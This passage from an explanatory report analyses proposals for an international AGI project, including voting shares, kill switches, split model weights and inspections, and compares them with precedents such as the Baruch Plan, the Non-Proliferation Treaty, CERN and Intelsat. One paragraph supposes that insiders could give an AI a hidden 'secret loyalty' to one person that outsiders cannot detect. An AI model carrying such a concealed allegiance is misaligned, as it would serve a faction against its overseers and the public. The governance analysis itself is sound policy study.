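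Nine countries would found the project: the five that already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later. States that stayed outside would still get some of the benefits, including a small reserved share of the equity, if they did not train frontier models themselves.

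The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be. A member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations elsewhere, and inspectors would check that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

These arrangements would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. However, MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it also works more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The temporary terms could therefore still apply when systems exist that many others would call AGI.

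Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the United States is more likely to agree to the project, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy, if other countries have real influence over only a few decisions. MacAskill admits that his details are "almost certainly off-base". In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

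### Who could decide what

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. Companies could own shares but would have no votes, so the more shares they bought, the larger each country's part of the vote would be. The last two columns show the two extremes:

| | Equity | Votes if countries buy all the shares on sale | Votes if companies buy them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
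| Eight other founders together | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| On sale to later members | 23% | 23% | 0% |

The table includes votes for the reserved 10 percent, although the draft is unclear about whether it carries any. If it does not, the American share of the votes is even larger.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill would require two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including the choice of company, limits on the AI's values and loyalties, the deployment of models, the release of weights, changes to the treaty, and a safety policy for scaling up models. Within that policy, the size and timing of training runs apparently need only a simple majority, as do changes to the threshold of 10²⁷ operations and permission to exceed it. If so, the United States could let an American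 company train a model above the threshold outside the project and refuse the same permission to a Dutch one. MacAskill does not say who would settle a dispute over whether a decision was major.

In the main proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If countries buy all the shares on sale, the United States will have 52 percent of the votes, enough to block any major decision but 14⅔ points short of passing one. The other eight founders will have 15 percent between them, so the nine can pass a decision together without votes from other countries. If a founder with more than a third of a point votes no, the United States will need votes from the non-founders, who hold the remaining 33 percent.

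Any four founders could also block a major decision, however little equity they had. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would together have 7.5 percent of the equity. This blocking power is the strongest check on the United States, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

That omission could let the United States make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. It would have the necessary two-thirds of the votes if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale. It would also have them at the start, before any of those shares were sold, unless unsold shares counted in the total. The other founders would therefore have good reason to insist on the version in the main proposal.

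### Safeguards against a takeover by the host

Votes would have little effect if the United States could seize the data centres once AGI existed. MacAskill would therefore put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

He would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. A footnote suggests protecting the decryption key with Shamir's secret sharing. This method hides the key, which is a number, as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each founder a different point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six founders can combine their points to find the key, but five can learn nothing about it from theirs.

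Dividing the weights would protect stored copies much better than a model in use. To run the model, the chips need the weights in usable form, and half of the chips would be in the United States.

MacAskill concedes in another footnote that the United States might not accept the kill switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But if each founder owned the chips located in its territory, the United States would keep half the computing power even if every other founder destroyed its chips.

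Bostrom suggests a shutdown switch that no country could use alone. Each participating country would regularly send a coded message to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. If nine countries held keys for sending them and the data centres needed four messages to keep running, six countries, a two-thirds majority, would have to withhold theirs to stop the work.

### Shares in a company instead of a treaty

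Bostrom designed this switch to protect investors. In one version of his plan, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" based in the United States would sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rival states, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. The US government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a product or developing a more advanced model, but would promise not to nationalise it or impose special punitive taxes. Bostrom also describes a version with several such companies, much as there are now, and does not choose between the two.

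He hopes that wide ownership would change people's incentives. If politicians, wealthy families and pension funds in many countries owned part of AGI Corp, they would lose money if a government seized the company. Rival states could profit from its success, which might make them less desperate to beat or sabotage it.

Much of what the plan needs already exists, which is a great advantage when time is short. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, anyone with access to the stock market could already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. Investors and courts also know how corporate law works, whereas a treaty would be slower and harder to arrange, and the organisation it created would be untested. Private investors could supply the money, so governments would not have to find hundreds of billions of dollars. Existing AI companies would probably also prefer new shareholders to nationalisation or a government-backed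 competitor. Governments could start with public promises to respect investors' rights and add a treaty later if one became possible.

Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they all owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly lower but still extremely high.

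This comparison works better for profits than for control, because Bostrom would allow different classes of shares. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. If AGI Corp issued 9,000 Class A shares, 900 Class B and 100 Class C, the Class C holders would get 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, but Class C might go only to "key parties", so millions of foreign shareholders could have almost no say.

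The plan also depends on the US government showing restraint just when AGI Corp has become immensely valuable or vital to national security. By default, the company would pay most of its taxes to the United States. The government could also restrict what the company sold abroad, and Bostrom accepts that this risk would probably lead rivals such as China to continue their own programmes.

Shared ownership would not by itself stop a race. To create a monopoly, the United States would have to license only one company and press other countries to ban competitors. Bostrom acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a joint intergovernmental one than for an American corporation, but he doubts that either is likely now. He points out that a joint laboratory would also need a separate ban on competitors.

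### Time to slow down and the danger of one owner

The main argument for a monopoly is that only a monopoly can slow down without being overtaken. Like Aschenbrenner, Brundage wants a large lead to allow time for safety work, but he would give that lead to a joint project. A small competitor then couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, because large numbers of AI researchers could by then be working on safety.

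The larger training runs in MacAskill's plan give a rough idea of how long a pause might last. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run 3 times as large as anyone else's would be about 8 months ahead of the trend, and one 10 times as large would be about 17 months ahead. The lead would be shorter if anyone outside the project sped up or stole its results. The larger runs would probably bring AGI closer, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for more control over its development. They would also soon become very expensive. On the trend he cites, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one 10 times as large would cost $10 trillion.

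Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question that assumption in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They consider merging all Western AGI development into one project with close ties to the US government, and tentatively conclude that this would do more harm than good. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause at the crucial time.

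Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. Competing companies have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct. They also sell their best systems to the public because otherwise a competitor will. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and insiders could more easily give an AI a secret loyalty to one person, because fewer outsiders would know how to detect it. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Governments could reduce this risk with checks and balances, or by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But these safeguards would be a matter of policy, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became extremely powerful.

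MacAskill proposes dividing control among several democracies, each of which would fear domination by the others and demand safeguards. A single democratic leader might want to become a dictator, but it is much less likely that most of the leaders in a coalition would. His voting rules only partly divide control, since the United States could make everyday decisions alone. Deployment counts as a major decision, but he does not say whether it includes use inside the project, where a small group could exploit a powerful system before anyone else had access.

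Competing companies could also slow down together if a compute limit or a rising ceiling bound them all, so slowing down doesn't require a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson consider it fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing among Western companies. A monopoly could probably react faster, because it could stop work as soon as its staff saw something alarming, without negotiating with anyone. But whoever had the authority to order that stop could also order a restart, or decide who may use the AI. This objection to a single shared project is weaker if one private company would win the race anyway, since that company's power might be even harder to check.

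A less dramatic danger is that a joint project could be incompetent, and Brundage admits that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. A country with a secret programme might also vote for delays so that it could catch up. Brundage suggests letting randomly selected people make some of the decisions, and planning in advance how to wind the project down if it fails. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes separating the team that estimates the risk of catastrophe from the people who manage that risk, and preparing plans for an attempted power grab from within. These measures would help honest leaders more than they would restrain dishonest ones, unless the monitors reported to someone the leaders could not dismiss.

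Slow decisions would be a serious problem if anyone outside the project were still racing to develop advanced AI. They would do less harm if the project had a true worldwide monopoly, and might even leave more time for safety.

### Helpful abilities first

If a joint project controlled all advanced AI, it could also hold back systems that would help people deal with the dangers. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly. Only the project could train very large models meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build other kinds of AI. Automating AI research worries him most because it could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive advantage.

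Meanwhile, governments would speed up the development of what he calls "artificial wisdom". This includes AI that makes forecasts, analyses policy, helps people reason about ethical problems, teaches decision-makers quickly and finds agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for it through grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy systems that met a set standard, or have the joint project build them. Some of these abilities would be useful even if a rival had them. For example, the United States and China could both gain if both had AI that was good at finding acceptable treaties.

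Few companies can afford training runs of this size, so inspectors could test each model at regular intervals during training or work inside the companies. MacAskill compares the ban to laws against fraud, which governments enforce even though no law can describe every possible fraud in advance.

The comparison may be too optimistic. General-purpose models learn many skills together, and writing software is both a valuable commercial skill and a large part of AI research. One reader of the proposal asked how anyone would define AI that can "meaningfully" do such research. MacAskill also worries that someone could train a permitted model further until it had forbidden abilities, and he is unsure whether the approach is technically feasible. If inspectors could not separate the skills, they would have to ban many profitable products or allow much of the research ability the project was supposed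 to control.

### China outside the founding group

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it, but he hopes China will join later. To make this easier, he also leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to the chip industry. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses in the World Trade Organization.

China would gain little influence by joining. Even if it bought all 23 percent of the shares on sale, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States and could not block a major decision alone. It would also have no founder's vote, no access to the kill switches and no part of the encrypted weights. It would need the project's permission for its own large training runs, and the United States could refuse that permission.

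Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to develop AGI could become a de facto world government. That would make the exclusion even more serious. The note recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under temporary terms, give major benefits to other countries and credibly reassure them that it will not violate their sovereignty. MacAskill expects democracies to be more willing to compromise and reflect on moral questions. But if leaders in Beijing also believed that the project could end up ruling the world, they would have a strong reason to race against it or sabotage it, and the reassurance would have to come from the same states they feared.

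Some other plans would involve China sooner. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together. Brundage wants the United States to lead at first but warns that the project cannot postpone the question of China for long. A United Nations project is probably more likely to include China. MacAskill accepts that his coalition could lead to racing or conflict if China stayed out, but he still prefers the coalition because he considers a UN project less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

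Unless China agreed to stop, the project would have a monopoly only among its members. If its hidden lead over China were about three months, as it is on public tests, it could pause for about that long, plus any time its larger training runs had added to that lead.

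## Precedents: nuclear control, environmental treaties, CERN and Intelsat

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs, a monopoly much like the one MAGIC would have over AI. The Soviet Union refused, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. People who draft AI agreements often discuss this failure, along with several treaties and joint projects that did better.

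### International ownership of atomic energy

The American proposal began with five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their paper, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. The consultants first studied the obvious plan, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

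Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would often have to guess at a country's intentions. They would need to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and a single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for other people's bad faith. Each government's suspicion of the others would also give it a motive to start a secret programme of its own.

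The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from individual nations. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments, universities and companies could be licensed to do nearly everything else, such as operating small research reactors.

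This would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is illegal, and inspectors can spot an illegal mine more easily than they can spot ore being diverted from a legal one. The Authority's research would keep its staff up to date, and they could do much of their inspecting during ordinary scientific work. Plants and stockpiles would be in many countries, so if the system collapsed and each government seized whatever was on its territory, none would have a large advantage.

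The scheme relied on uranium being essential for making atomic energy on a large scale. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly harder if people might soon make atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium in AI. But as algorithms improve, a given ability requires fewer chips, so AI is gradually moving towards the harder situation that Barnard and colleagues were relieved not to face.

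They also relied on the Authority leasing governments "denatured" material that supposedly could not be used in weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing material in this way is not technically possible. An AI agreement would have a similar problem if the owner of a permitted model could retrain it for forbidden work.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

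President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but made the terms harsher. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, whom no permanent member of the Security Council could protect with its veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

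Baruch defended the loss of the veto by arguing that a violation would leave too little time for a long debate. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Critics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann replied that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule could stop them.

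The order of the steps mattered more. The consultants had admitted, in a passage quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that any plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly. The committee they reported to estimated that the information needed just to discuss the proposal might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Baruch's version reduced this risk for the United States by starting with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

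Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and scientific progress. The plan would have required it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything comparable. If the United States then withdrew, it would have learned a lot while giving up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it alone would have had to destroy any.

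The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's objections to the American plan in February 1947. He called it one-sided because it would give one country a monopoly and put off a ban on the bomb indefinitely. He argued that states had banned the use of poison gas in war, so they could ban atomic weapons now and work out the controls later. A month later, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said that an authority with unlimited control could interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs, including its economy.

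The Soviet side also feared being outvoted. According to an account on the National Library of New Zealand's website, it argued that the Authority would be an international trust run by the United States through a voting majority it could always count on. The commission's vote gave this complaint some support. At the end of December 1946, it approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption. China would be in a similar position if it joined an AI project in which it could not block major decisions.

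### Why nobody gave up the bomb

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his papers showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But that control would have operated within the Security Council's system, where he had a veto, and looking cooperative was useful propaganda. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

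Many American officials were no keener on international control. They were rapidly bringing soldiers home from Europe, where large Soviet forces remained, and did not want to give up the atomic deterrent without firm controls, as OSTI's *international control* explains. They also expected to stay ahead for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and surprised most American military planners.

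Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle in inspection. The Americans would have needed extensive access to the Soviet Union to be sure it was not building a bomb, and Soviet leaders would have seen that much access as a threat to their survival. Rendall and colleagues expect an international AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles.

In several ways AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology was in 1946. Governments owned nearly all nuclear technology, while private companies develop AI and already sell it around the world. Hiroshima had also shown the world what the bomb could do. And a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which the gains from AI level off.

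Other differences from 1946 might help. Today's great powers know more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider their interests less opposed. In 1946, the Soviet Union was asked to give up a weapon that it had never built and that the United States had already used. China's best public AI models are now only months behind the American ones, so a limit that bound both countries would be less lopsided.

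### Fixed ratios between navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each country's strength relative to the others. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had all begun to build battleships that they could barely afford. The treaty set a maximum total tonnage for each of five navies:

| | Battleships and battlecruisers, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
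| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five countries stopped building battleships for ten years, and they scrapped many that were already afloat or under construction.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60, because its naval planners believed they needed the larger fleet to defend Japanese waters against the US Navy. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60 percent if pressed. Japan accepted 60 percent, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, so the American fleet would have had to fight far from a strong base.

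The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval officers could watch or read about, so a fleet of them would have been almost impossible to hide.

The limits on battleships largely held for almost 15 years, but the navies began to compete in other ways. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so all five navies built cruisers of the maximum size. In 1930 three of them agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. By then many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

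An AI treaty could set a similar ratio for chips. A ratio of five to three in favor of the United States would turn its present lead over China into a legal right, and China would probably resent this as Japan did. A ratio of chips would also be a worse measure of relative strength than a ratio of battleships. Rebuilding an old ship with better guns or engines took years and improved it only modestly, whereas an AI developer can install a better algorithm on every chip it owns, perhaps within days, without anyone outside seeing a change.

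### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted that several states had nuclear weapons, which the Baruch Plan was meant to prevent. It recognised the five states that had already tested them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

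The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. If a country holds that much in a quickly usable form, inspectors aim to detect any diversion within a month. The IAEA bases this target on how long a violator would need to build a weapon. The designers of an AI treaty would likewise have to base their detection targets on how long it takes to train a dangerous model.

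In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspection of national nuclear programmes has therefore worked better than Barnard and colleagues expected, although the treaty is not the only reason. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and both superpowers pressed their allies not to build one.

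The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors discovered the extent of this only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept them. North Korea joined, obtained nuclear technology, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues made the terms for leaving their proposed AI agreement strict to stop a state from doing something similar.

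The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to prove anything important to each other. It therefore offers some support for the idea that the United States and China could jointly hold back everyone else, but none for the idea that inspectors could reassure them about each other. Nuclear material is also easier to account for than software, because someone with access to a trained model could copy it in minutes.

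### Washington and Moscow

The better precedent for reassurance between rivals is the series of treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. The first agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side used satellites to count the other's launchers, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries put more of them on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A treaty that counted only AI chips could fail in the same way.

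Later treaties allowed more intrusive checks. Under a 1987 agreement, the two countries destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, almost 2,700 in total, and sent inspectors to each other's bases to watch. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year.

These treaties, together with the end of the Cold War, helped reduce the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. They ended as relations worsened again. The United States left a treaty on missile defence in 2002. It left the 1987 agreement in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia suspended New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

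While New START's limits lasted, a little cheating would not have mattered much. If one side had hidden 50 warheads, it would have had about 3 percent more than the treaty allowed, and the other could still have destroyed the cheater's cities in retaliation. Inspectors therefore did not need to find every warhead. Hidden chips could matter far more if they let one state start an intelligence explosion, so an AI agreement would need inspectors who missed much less.

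### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The first members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the scientific evidence became stronger and substitutes became cheaper, they agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has stopped making about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

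Trade rules gave governments a strong reason to join. Members could not buy the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. As membership grew, outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with, so they lost more by staying out. The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders is meant to work similarly.

Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply. Many still hesitated to join, because they had done little of the damage and could not easily afford the substitutes. In 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the added cost. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The committee has since approved more than $4 billion in funding.

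The members can also speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the richer countries and a majority of the poorer ones. The decision then binds all members. A compute limit that had to fall as algorithms improved would need a similar procedure, though neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on this.

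Scientists can check much of the treaty's effect by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. A secret AI training run releases no gas that a neighbouring country could measure, although a large data centre's heavy electricity use might be detectable.

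CFCs were also much easier to give up. The United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if few other countries did the same, because the cuts would reduce deaths and medical costs from skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, could profit from selling substitutes. An AI company has no substitute that would earn nearly as much as a more capable model, and a government that stopped alone would worry about falling behind.

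### CERN

CERN shows that governments can run a laboratory together for decades. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, when none of them could easily afford a large particle accelerator alone and many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council. Physicists at CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 with the world's most powerful accelerator.

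CERN's founders avoided the subjects most likely to divide them. Its convention requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results. No member can gain much over the others from a discovery that everyone can read about, and particle physics rarely leads to a product. The best-known exception is the World Wide Web, which a CERN scientist invented in 1989, and CERN gave the software away in 1993.

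Soviet physicists worked with CERN during much of the Cold War, but such openness had limits even in a field with little military value. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's members decided to end their cooperation with Russia, and the cooperation agreement lapsed in November 2024.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's budget rules and council, but its members could sell its results or use them in a war. They would care much more than CERN's members do about who could use the results first, and requiring the laboratory to publish everything would give its most dangerous discoveries to anyone with enough chips. The laboratory would also be far more expensive than CERN, whose yearly budget is well under 1 percent of what companies now spend on AI infrastructure.

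### Intelsat

Intelsat, which is closer to AI commercially, grew out of the space race. In April 1961 the Soviet Union, which had already launched the first satellite, put the first man in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a worldwide satellite system, where American technology was already ahead.

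According to Forethought, the United States could have built the satellite network alone, and its allies put little pressure on it to share. But a jointly owned network would promote the West better, especially in developing countries, and would carry American culture there. The government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which was working on satellites in medium-altitude orbits. Those satellites needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Officials preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator. These could work with simpler ground stations, which would also help the American armed forces abroad.

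Congress created a private company called COMSAT in 1962 to set up the network with other countries. The public owned half of its shares and telecommunications companies the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. In August 1964 they signed an interim agreement with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

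Intelsat's members put in capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received service, a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. They could compete for contracts, but COMSAT, which managed the system, was supposed to choose suppliers on price and quality. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within a country also counted, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii increased the US share.

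The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17 percent in total, taken from the founders in proportion to their shares, so the American share could fall only to 61 × 0.83, or just over 50 percent. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 percent and the minimum as 50.5, but 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9.)

The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not decide everything alone. On 14 kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 between them, so at least some European countries had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5 points became enough for certain decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. If Canada, Japan and Australia all supported the United States, the Europeans could then delay a launch but not prevent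 it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time for the moon landing. Countries reached the agreement quickly, partly because the Americans kept the United Nations out of it. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays there and that developing countries would insist on one vote each.

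The parties also moved quickly because they put off their hardest disagreements. The United States agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. It wanted control over the early decisions, above all the choice of orbit, and was willing to give up some later influence to get it. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979 and made it easier for groups of countries to launch regional systems.

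Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A Soviet rival began in 1971 but stayed small. National and regional satellite systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took business from Intelsat. Competition forced it to lower its prices in rich countries. Its rules required it to charge the same everywhere, so it also had to lower prices in poor countries, where customers had fewer alternatives. After the Cold War, the United States had much less reason to use satellites to win international support. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

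Forethought concludes from this history that the leading country can gain by sharing control. Satellites are an imperfect analogy for AI, however. AGI would have much greater military value, so the United States would be less willing to share it. Governments also know less about building AI than they knew about satellites. They had paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled every American rocket.

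On the other hand, the United States depends on its allies more in AI, especially for advanced chips, so they have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. This could bring them better terms but also slow the talks. If the profits from AGI were enormous, even a small share might persuade a country to join.

Intelsat's promise to renegotiate is the hardest part to copy. Like Intelsat, MacAskill's draft starts with temporary terms that favour the United States. In 1964 the allies could accept such terms because they expected to be in a stronger position when the second negotiation began. If AGI gave the host country a rapidly growing lead, its partners would be in a much weaker position by then. Forethought concedes that this would make the United States less willing to give up influence, and leaves open whether anyone could hold a member with a decisive advantage to its promises.

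Intelsat was also an alliance against the Soviet Union rather than an agreement with it. A rival building its own satellites did no great harm, because nobody feared that satellites would escape human control. A coalition developing AGI would have to worry more about a Chinese project.

### What the cases can support

| | Purpose | Members | Voting | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
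| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Own all dangerous atomic work | All states, if they agreed | No veto over punishment | International ownership and inspectors | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Fix the relative size of navies | Five naval powers | None | Ordinary observation | Held for battleships until 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Nearly all states | One vote each on the IAEA's board | IAEA inspectors | Nine nuclear states |
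| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, 1972–2026 | Limit or cut nuclear arsenals | Two | Both must agree | Satellites, later also inspectors | Large cuts, but the last limits have expired |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Protect the ozone layer | All UN members | Two-thirds, with majorities of richer and poorer countries | National reports and air measurements | About 99 percent phased out |
| CERN, 1954 | Do physics research | Mostly European states | One vote each | Little needed | Still running |
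| Intelsat, 1964 | Build a satellite network | The US and its allies, later many others | Weighted by use | Little needed | Worked well, privatised in 2001 |

Rivals have accepted limits on things they could count, when a small violation would not decide a war. Governments have also run joint projects for decades, mostly with countries they trusted or in fields where they had little to fight over. In none of these cases did rivals jointly own a technology that could give one of them power over the other. The Baruch Plan was the one attempt at this, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from a single failure, since one large shock at the time could have produced a different result. They think the way officials formed their beliefs and strategies is better evidence than the outcome.

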